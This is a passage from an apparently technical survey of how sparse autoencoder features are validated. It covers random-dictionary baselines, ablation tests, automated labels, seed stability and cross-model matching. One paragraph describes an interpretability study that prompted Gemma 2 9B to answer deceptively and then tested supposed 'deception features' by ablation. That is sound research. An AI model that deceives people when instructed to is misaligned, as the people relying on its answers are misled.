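Explained variance can be even more misleading on real activations. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a passage, have enormous activations along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Their dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. It would make sense to report both figures.

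For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three kinds of partly random ones. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. A *frozen encoder* fixes at random what each latent responds to, so training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

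| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test in which the researcher copies selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages the edit's success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues measured label quality as the accuracy of predictions made from the label. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents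 scored above 0.7.

Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probes in 21 and better editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. But the gaps are small enough that a label score of 0.9 or an editing score of 0.7 can't by itself show that a dictionary has the right directions.

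It is less clear what we can learn about the features themselves from the baselines, because two of them are less random than they sound. Label scores and probes depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is the stricter control for these two measures, and it does worse on both. Soft freezing is also fairly permissive, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that point. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to such a feature to about 0.31. Single-latent probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the permissive limit doesn't fully explain the baseline's scores.

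The editing results are informative mainly for the layer in the table. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave every other fact intact, and in the other two layers even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new method and reporting the gap on each metric.

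### Holding back known categories

Another check is to withhold the labels for known categories and see whether the extraction still finds those categories. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this with the vision model DINOv3 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on unlabelled images, then tested them on ADE20K, a separate image collection in which annotators have outlined objects such as toilets and people. For each object class, they found the latent that best picked out the image patches showing it. They counted the class as covered if that latent reached an average precision of 0.3, where 1 means that every patch of the class ranked above every other patch.

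An ordinary ReLU autoencoder covered 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for PCA, 8% for Semi-NMF and 3% for *k*-means. A Matryoshka autoencoder with a TopK rule covered 58%. The comparison with PCA is somewhat uneven, since Beattie and colleagues tried at most 1,024 PCA components and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a good match. But *k*-means had 16,384 clusters, as many as the autoencoder had latents, and covered the fewest classes.

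A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still rediscover few classes. The same kind of dictionary had lower reconstruction error on Perception Encoder, another vision model, than on DINOv3 (though with twice as many active latents), but it covered only 9% of the classes. The dictionary may have failed to find these classes, or Perception Encoder may not represent them as separate directions.

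Beattie and colleagues then tested a dictionary trained on 56,300 fish images. It had latents for seven of the ten body parts that biologists had marked in other images, but it did worse on parts that appeared in few patches. This agrees with the synthetic results on rare features and is discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover rare things.

Their last test was on *Heliconius* butterflies, where different species have evolved nearly identical wings. For each latent, they computed 2|*P* − 0.5|, where *P* is the probability that a random image of one subspecies gives a higher value than a random image of its mimic. A score of 1 means perfect separation. In all three pairs, the latent with the highest score corresponded to a trait that specialists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. The ranking used subspecies names but no information about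 traits.

One of the researchers, a butterfly expert, judged whether the latents matched known traits. The result would be stronger if the expert had also judged randomly chosen latents without knowing which ones were random. Beattie and colleagues do not claim a new biological discovery. Their results give more reason to investigate an unfamiliar latent from the same dictionary, but each such latent still needs its own evidence.

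### Changing a latent and watching the output

A latent can pass both of these checks even if the model doesn't use it. As the BERT example showed, a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. To show that a latent has a particular role, such as carrying information about a sentence's subject to the verb, a researcher has to show that intervening on the latent changes the output as expected for that role and changes little else.

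The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes one latent's contribution from the activation:

*h*′ = *h* − *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the latent's value and *d*ᵢ its direction. This is the same as setting the latent to zero, decoding, and adding back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. Without that last step, the output would also change because of the reconstruction error, and the researcher might blame the latent for it. *Steering* adds a multiple of *d*ᵢ instead. Ablation tests whether the model needs the latent on inputs where it fires, and steering tests whether the latent can produce the effect elsewhere.

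Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to distinguish information that a model uses from information that can merely be decoded from its activations. They told Gemma 2 9B to give deceptive "True" or "False" answers to questions about factual statements. They then ranked the latents of a public dictionary in two ways: by how closely each latent's direction aligned with a probe that reads truth from the model's activations, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

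Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for latents high on both lists against 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

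The shared latents apparently push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. Ablating them on 800 statements changed the answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, and the answers became no more accurate. This pattern doesn't support the label "deception features".

Any ablation does some damage, so the effect of ablating a candidate latent should be compared with the effect of ablating similar latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared sets of latents associated with tasks that a model learns from its prompt with 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity. Ablating the task-associated sets lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, and the random sets did not account for the drop. For single latents, *From Geometric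 Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a ratio: the change in the intended output divided by the average change in all other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the latent affects the intended output about as much as it affects the others on average.

A large number of influential latents proves little. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used a gradient-based estimate to count the latents with a causal effect. The count was 328 in a real dictionary but rose to 3,040 with a random encoder, because almost every latent then fired.

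Some ablation effects are artefacts of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan noticed that a dictionary often rebuilds a huge activation along one direction from several latents that each point partly elsewhere. For example,

10 × (0.8, 0.6) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (16, 0).

Zeroing the second latent leaves (8, 6), and the 6 is a signal the model never produced. Removing either latent therefore does a lot of damage, even if neither represents anything. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the most important latents that lay outside the dominant direction, which did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing those latents entirely. Few of these latents reappeared when Delisle and Tan retrained the dictionary.

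One remedy for an existing dictionary is to drop every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more before ranking the rest. The test changed five of the top 50 latents to switch a model between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if the model's choice changed with the subject of the sentence and not with another noun. With this correction, the success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, it was about 64% with or without the correction.

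### Necessity across layers and dictionaries

The largest set of single-latent ablations tested latents that respond to one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such latents at every layer of five models and measured the model's score for that word. As controls, they used other latents of similar strength from the same dictionary. Ablating the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. They had selected the single-word latents because their directions resembled the word's embedding, and this resemblance alone could have produced the effect. However, the effect remained in eight of nine cases when the controls resembled embeddings just as closely.

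Ablating a latent often had a tiny effect. It changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of the latents for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. A statistically significant average effect therefore doesn't show that the model depends on a given latent.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablating them in the first quarter. Ablation in the early layers did more damage to the layers that followed, so a researcher who looked only at the final output would underestimate the effect of the early latents.

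Whether a latent is necessary depends on who trained the dictionary. After ablating a latent, Cho and colleagues ranked all words by how strongly the remaining activation pointed to them. In Llama Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, the target word's rank at most doubled for 96% to 98% of latents, which suggests that other latents also carried the word. In Gemma Scope on Gemma 2, the figure was 62% to 71%. The different models may explain some of this gap. But two dictionary families for the same Gemma models also differed in how much damage ablating matched latents did, and the activation function didn't explain this difference.

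If ablating a latent has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy. Ablating the latent together with others that fire on the same word can help distinguish these cases. Steering tests can also mislead, because a method that matches directions regardless of sign can return the exact opposite of the intended direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a toy model in which steering along such a reversed direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, because a ReLU clipped the result.

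### Writing and scoring a label

Automated labelling uses two language models, or the same one twice. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, the first model receives up to 15 passages on which the latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. The second receives the description and 100 new passages, and predicts which ones the latent fires on. The latent fires at various strengths on 50 of these passages, and the other 50 are random ones on which it doesn't fire. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

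A latent's strongest examples make it look easier to interpret than it is. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to pick out, from several passages, the one on which a latent did not fire. They were right 78% of the time when the other passages came from the top tenth of the latent's activations, and their accuracy was up to 20% higher with those passages than with ones from the weakest activations. A label based on the top tenth may be wrong about most of the inputs on which the latent fires. The obvious remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activations.

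Labels also tend to be too general. One latent from Heap and colleagues' trained model fired on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development" in each of its top three passages. Its label was "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business", followed by a remark about growth and progress. The label for the "trainers" latent in an untrained model was even worse. It mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, although two of the latent's top three passages were about shoes and medical equipment. Cho and colleagues found that 36% of the automatic labels for single-word latents in GPT-2 didn't contain the word.

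A test on random passages seldom catches this kind of error, because random passages are rarely close to the topic. But a label that is too broad usually fails when someone writes new passages from it and runs them through the model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that the website Neuronpedia labeled as responding to web development instructions. Passages written to fit that label didn't activate the latent at all, but passages about the programming language Dart and its package Flutter activated it strongly. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

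The choice of language model also affects the score. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen and Mistral on the same latents in Pythia-1.4B. The average score was 0.55 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.67 when they swapped roles. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different models often produce contradictory labels for one latent, and that a bad result can come from the latent, the labelling model or the metric. If several models disagree, it is worth checking whether the latent has a coherent pattern before trying to improve the label's wording.

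### A legal-text latent through the four checks

Suppose a dictionary has a latent whose strongest activations are all on clauses from leases and licence agreements. As controls, the researcher trains the same kind of dictionary on a randomised copy of the model, and another with a frozen encoder on the real model. She uses half of her labelled passages to choose the latent in each dictionary that best separates legal from other passages, and the other half to measure how well it does so. The randomised model's dictionary will probably contain a latent for a word like "lessee", which may separate the passages quite well. She therefore repeats the measurement on legal passages that contain no such words. If her candidate now does no better than the control latents, it is a detector of legal vocabulary.

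For the rediscovery check, she takes 50 kinds of document she did not use to build the dictionary, such as recipes, obituaries and court opinions, and counts how many have a matching latent. If 40 do, the method evidently works for document types. If only three do, the legal latent could still be real, but she has less reason to trust the dictionary on document types that nobody has named.

She then ablates the latent on new passages. Suppose this lowers the log-probability of the correct next word by an average of 0.30 in legal passages and 0.02 in other formal prose, while ablating other latents of similar strength lowers it by 0.03 in both. The model therefore uses the latent for legal text. To find out what the latent does there, she checks which words lost probability. If they are mostly "shall" and "herein", the latent may control the style of legal writing and have little to do with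 its content.

At least three labels would still fit the strongest passages, so she writes passages on which the labels disagree.

| Passage | "Legal text" | "Formal prose" | "Words like *hereinafter*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lease in traditional language | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| A lease in plain English | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A bishop's letter of condolence | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| A joke menu with "hereinafter 'the Soup'" | Silent | Silent | Fires |

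The strongest passages all belong in the first row, and random passages mostly belong in none. All three labels could therefore score close to 100% on the standard test, and only the last three rows can distinguish them. If the latent fires on both leases but not on the letter or the menu, "legal text" is the best of the three labels. If it fires on the traditional lease and the menu but not on the other two, she should name it after the words, even if it looks like a latent for law.

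## Repeating the extraction on the same model

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. Suppose a researcher extracts dictionaries from two language models and finds that 30% of their latents match. The models may have mostly different features, or the extraction may return mostly different latents every time she runs it. To find out, she has to repeat the extraction on one model with a new seed. If the two runs on that model also share only 30% of their latents, the 30% match between the models is not evidence that they differ. If the runs share 90%, the models probably do differ, at least in what this method can extract.

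If a latent seldom reappears when the extraction is repeated on the same model, then whether it turns up in another model depends largely on which runs the researcher compares. Peng and colleagues' persistence tests also changed the dictionary size or the training text, so a latent could fail them and still be stable when only the seed changes.

### Counting reappearances

Two dictionaries for the same layer share an activation space, so a researcher can compare their directions by cosine similarity. Latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another, so she first has to decide which latents to compare. She can either match each latent to the nearest direction in the other dictionary or pair all the latents one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing efficiently.

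The two rules can disagree. Suppose latents A and B in the first run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 with latent X in the second run, and 0.3 and 0.2 with latent Y. The nearest-match rule matches both A and B to X. The one-to-one rule pairs B with X and A with Y, because 0.85 + 0.3 is more than 0.9 + 0.2, so A ends up with a poor match. In practice this seldom matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules matched almost exactly the same latents.

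They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They took one run as the anchor and estimated the *reappearance probability* of each of its latents as

*p*ᵢ = (number of other runs with a direction whose cosine similarity to *d*ᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95,

where *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction. If a latent for leases has a match in 71 of the 95 other runs, its estimated probability is 0.75, give or take 0.09. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if the estimate is at least 0.95, which takes 91 matches, and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05, which allows four. So many runs are expensive, but a small number can mislead. With only two comparison runs, the latent for leases would match in both of them 56% of the time and look perfectly stable.

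A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about ±0.04. When one direction is compared with 16,384 random ones, the size of these dictionaries, the highest similarity averages at most √(2 ln 16,384 / 768), or about 0.16.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because the directions in a real dictionary are not spread evenly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated an entire trained dictionary, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other run. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, so stability distinguished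 the trained network from the random one, which label scores often fail to do.

A match at 0.7 can still be loose, as the earlier example of mixed atoms showed.

### Why one study found 30% and another 75%

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) drew attention to the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found a mean reappearance probability of about 0.75. Both figures estimate how likely an average latent is to reappear in another run, but the experiments differ in several ways.

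| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of an MLP block | Residual stream |
| Latents | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Requirement for a match | Encoder and decoder assignments pick the same partner, and both similarities reach 0.7 | Nearest decoder direction reaches 0.7 |
| Average share matched | 30% | About 75% |

The matching requirement accounts for some of the gap, since two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction but fire on different inputs. Paulo and Belrose would reject such a pair if the encoder rows differed enough, but Gerasimov and colleagues would accept it.

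Dictionary size may account for more. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and so did Peng and colleagues in a check on Google's embedding model. When latents were matched by decoder direction alone, 92% matched across seeds in dictionaries of 512 latents, but only 55% in dictionaries of 32,768. The effect varies, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Nobody has separated the effects of model, size and matching rule, so we can't conclude that GPT-2's features are more than twice as reproducible as Llama's.

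Latents also recur unevenly, which an average doesn't show. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. About 35% of latents had no match in any of eight other runs, compared with the roughly 1% expected if every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run. Some latents evidently recur reliably while others hardly ever do. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split on GPT-2, where 45% to 52% of latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, depending on the measurement.

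### What stable and unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still lowered explained variance and worsened next-word prediction far more than removing the unstable ones. The stable latents therefore account for most of what the dictionary contributes to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

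The labels of stable and unstable latents also differ. Among latents with good label scores, "substring" occurs in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar phrases. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

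Throwing away every latent that fails to recur would be a mistake, because Paulo and Belrose show some with sensible labels. One fired on articles and other common words in legal language, such as disclaimers and licensing terms, and its label predicted where it fired with 91% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast, so it isn't typical. But a researcher who had only the first run would have had no reason to doubt the legal-language latent, even though the second run didn't find it.

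Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Suppose one run covers a three-dimensional region with latents along its three axes, and another run has a latent that points equally along all three. That latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each axis, so it counts as unmatched even though the first run's latents can reconstruct it exactly.

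The unstable latents effectively spanned 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equally large set of stable latents. The main dimensions from one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs about as well as that run's own. This is evidence for shared structure, but the shared subspace is large. Even a random subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would capture around 60% of the squared length of an average direction in the model's space.

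A synthetic test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 80 ordinary directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the ordinary directions in nearly every run. Directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane itself better than chance. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, and Bhalla and colleagues suggested curved features as another possible cause.

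### How the training recipe affects stability

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local minima. Runs from different starting points can end in different minima. The sparsity rule affects how much the runs differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same GPT-2 layer.

| Type of autoencoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
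|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 10% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3% | 62% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 3% | 72% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels. The old L1 penalty gives by far the most stable latents but worse reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite in their settings, possibly because the dictionaries had different numbers of dead latents.

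Within TopK, allowing more active latents makes the dictionary less stable. In an extreme case on Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with *k* = 64 and 3% with *k* = 256. Most latents in the *k* = 256 dictionary were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. These results don't show that a smaller *k* is better, because a dictionary with too few active latents could merge the same features in every run.

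Training on more text reduces instability up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues went from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to when to stop. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million. The smallest run reconstructed activations nearly as well as the largest, but shared only 2% of its latents with it by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The share rose to 17% with 25 million activations and 29% with 50 million.

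Those percentages may even be higher than independent runs would give. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from another set of dictionaries, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both runs, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

### Crowded directions recur more often

To avoid extra runs, Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents are stable using six statistics from a single run, such as how often a latent fires and how much worse the reconstruction gets without it. The best predictor was *crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. All six statistics together reached 87%.

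Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to recur more reliably across runs than crowded ones, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom. A crowded latent might also look stable only because it matches a neighbour of its true counterpart. To rule this out, they compared when matched latents fire. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions, whereas the second-best match hardly correlated with the latent at all. The matches therefore seem genuine.

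This finding is compatible with unstable latents sharing a smaller region, because directions can be confined to 450 dimensions and still have no close neighbours there.

The predictor also works on other models. When Lim and colleagues fitted it to Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-410M, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly. On GPT-2 it ranked 77% correctly, but only after they rescaled the statistics to suit GPT-2. Without the rescaling, it did worse than guessing. A researcher with one dictionary could use such a predictor to decide which latents are worth further runs.

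### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can point the same way and fire on the same inputs without being interchangeable. Li (2026) tested this on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

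Twelve percent of pairs passed in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second dictionary with one whose directions stayed random. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, between 59% and 89% passed, while no pairs below that level passed.

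The reason is easiest to see at the layer where the ablation takes place. There the squared difference between the two latents' contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the directions, *ρ* measures how similarly the latents fire across inputs, and *r* is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. Even with the most favourable *r*, this can't be lower than 1 − (*cρ*)². For the difference to be at most 0.25, *cρ* must therefore be at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.7 has a difference of at least 0.51, however closely the firing agrees. So the usual threshold is far above chance but too low to show that two latents do the same thing.

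This calculation also takes little compute on real latents, because it needs no pass through the later layers. Its predictions of the full test's outcome were wrong for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. One error persisted on new images, for a pair of latents that contributed much the same at the edited layer but had different effects on the output. Li tested only vision models with L1 autoencoders, so the pass rates for language models are unknown.

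### Archetypal, ordered and pooled dictionaries

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries from different runs agree by changing the training method. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that the matched directions of two TopK runs on DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their *archetypal* autoencoder requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations or, in a relaxed version, to stay close to one. In practice, they average the centres of clusters of activations. They reported much better agreement between runs, which they attributed to this constraint.

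In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute the explanation. The archetypal runs all start with the same cluster centres as their directions, so they agree perfectly before training begins. The ordinary runs used for comparison start from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same cluster centres as starting directions and measured the average distance between matched latents, where 0 means identical.

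| Training method | Distance on DINOv2 | Distance on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The shared start accounts for the whole improvement, and the constraint makes agreement worse. When Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal runs on Pythia from different directions, the runs converged about half as fast as ordinary ones. They tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model, so the constraint could still help elsewhere.

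Cosine similarity can make cluster centres look more alike than they are if the average activation is far from zero, because all the centres then point roughly towards it. On Pythia, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine similarity between different centres from 0.36 to almost zero. Anyone who compares directions by cosine similarity should check for this problem.

Shared starting weights can affect other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers.

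*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka idea to ordered autoencoders, in which every latent has its own place in a sequence. The first latent, the first two, the first three and so on must each reconstruct the activations as well as possible. Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true dictionary in the right order, but they assume conditions under which the dictionary is already unique apart from its order. Since matching ignores order, the theorem gives no reason to expect more latents to recur.

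Any gain must therefore come from easier training, and the results are mixed. On synthetic data, the average similarity between runs was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but average stability across the whole dictionary was lower.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the results of several ordinary runs. They collect all the latents, drop near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and scored slightly better on probing and labels, but slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained for the same short time from random weights. Pooling seems the most useful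 of these remedies, although it multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of runs.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. A researcher who fixed the same random directions in every run would get perfect agreement on directions that have nothing to do with the network. Archetypal runs with a shared start have a milder form of this problem. Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend tracking the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the data are making the runs converge, but if it is zero from the start, their agreement is not evidence.

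Ordered autoencoders and those with an L1 penalty can start from different random weights. If runs with the same training objective agree, the result doesn't depend on the seed, but it might still depend on the objective. In the earlier example of legal text and formal tone, every run with an L1 penalty could learn the same rotated directions because the penalty favours them.

Repeated runs can share errors, as Wang and colleagues' synthetic data show. Directions from two ordinary TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true directions. If the runs' errors had been unrelated, their directions should have been less similar to each other than to the true ones.

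With pooling, the evidence comes from the original runs, which found the same latents despite starting from different weights. The stability of the pooled dictionary is not further evidence, because Gerasimov and colleagues chose its latents for their stability. Some of these latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the brief final training, presumably because those directions improved the reconstruction.

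Even the runs with different starting weights were not fully independent. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same text in the same order for every run. Fel and colleagues varied the order but kept the starting directions fixed. Lim and colleagues suspect that a shared order makes runs easier to match. If so, the published reappearance rates are somewhat too high.

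## Matching separately extracted features across models

Repeating an extraction shows how reliable a method is on one model, but researchers also want to know whether their findings hold for other models. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a proposal researchers call the *universality hypothesis*. A circuit here is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

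Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four classifiers with different designs, along with detectors for places where fine detail borders on blur. They called this evidence anecdotal. They suspected the hypothesis was true but thought such simple visual features might be exceptions. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they will have to study every important model separately.

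### Two models have no common axes

Cosine similarity can match latents from two dictionaries for the same layer, but not latents from two different models. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. If the widths are equal, the cosine is defined but not meaningful, because each model's axes are arbitrary. The models may also differ in their number of layers and in how they divide text into tokens. Retraining a dictionary on the same model changes many of its latents, so even the latents of two identical models wouldn't match perfectly.

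Both models can read the same text, however, so researchers usually compare when the latents fire:

1. Run the same text through both models and divide it into spans that both tokenizers respect. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, cut the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary. If one splits "hereinafter" into "here", "in" and "after" and the other into "herein" and "after", the shared spans are "herein" and "after".
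2. Record the activation of every latent on every span, averaging over tokens where a span contains several.
3. Compute the correlation between each latent in model A and each latent in model B.
4. Keep the best partner for each latent in A. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best partner.
5. Shuffle the spans for one model and repeat steps 3 and 4, to see how well unrelated latents match.

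The correlation between latents with activations *u* and *v* is

*r* = average of (*u* − μ*ᵤ*)(*v* − μ*ᵥ*) / (σ*ᵤ*σ*ᵥ*),

where μ is a latent's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. It doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. The average includes spans where only one of the two latents fires, because, as *SharedSAE* (2026) points out, those are real disagreements.

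Two highly correlated latents can still differ in important ways. Suppose that 2% of the spans are legal text and that half of these come from contracts. If one latent fires equally strongly on all legal text and another does so only on contracts, their correlation is 0.70. Olah and colleagues similarly warned that in vision models, detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated without being the same feature.

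### The best of thousands of candidates

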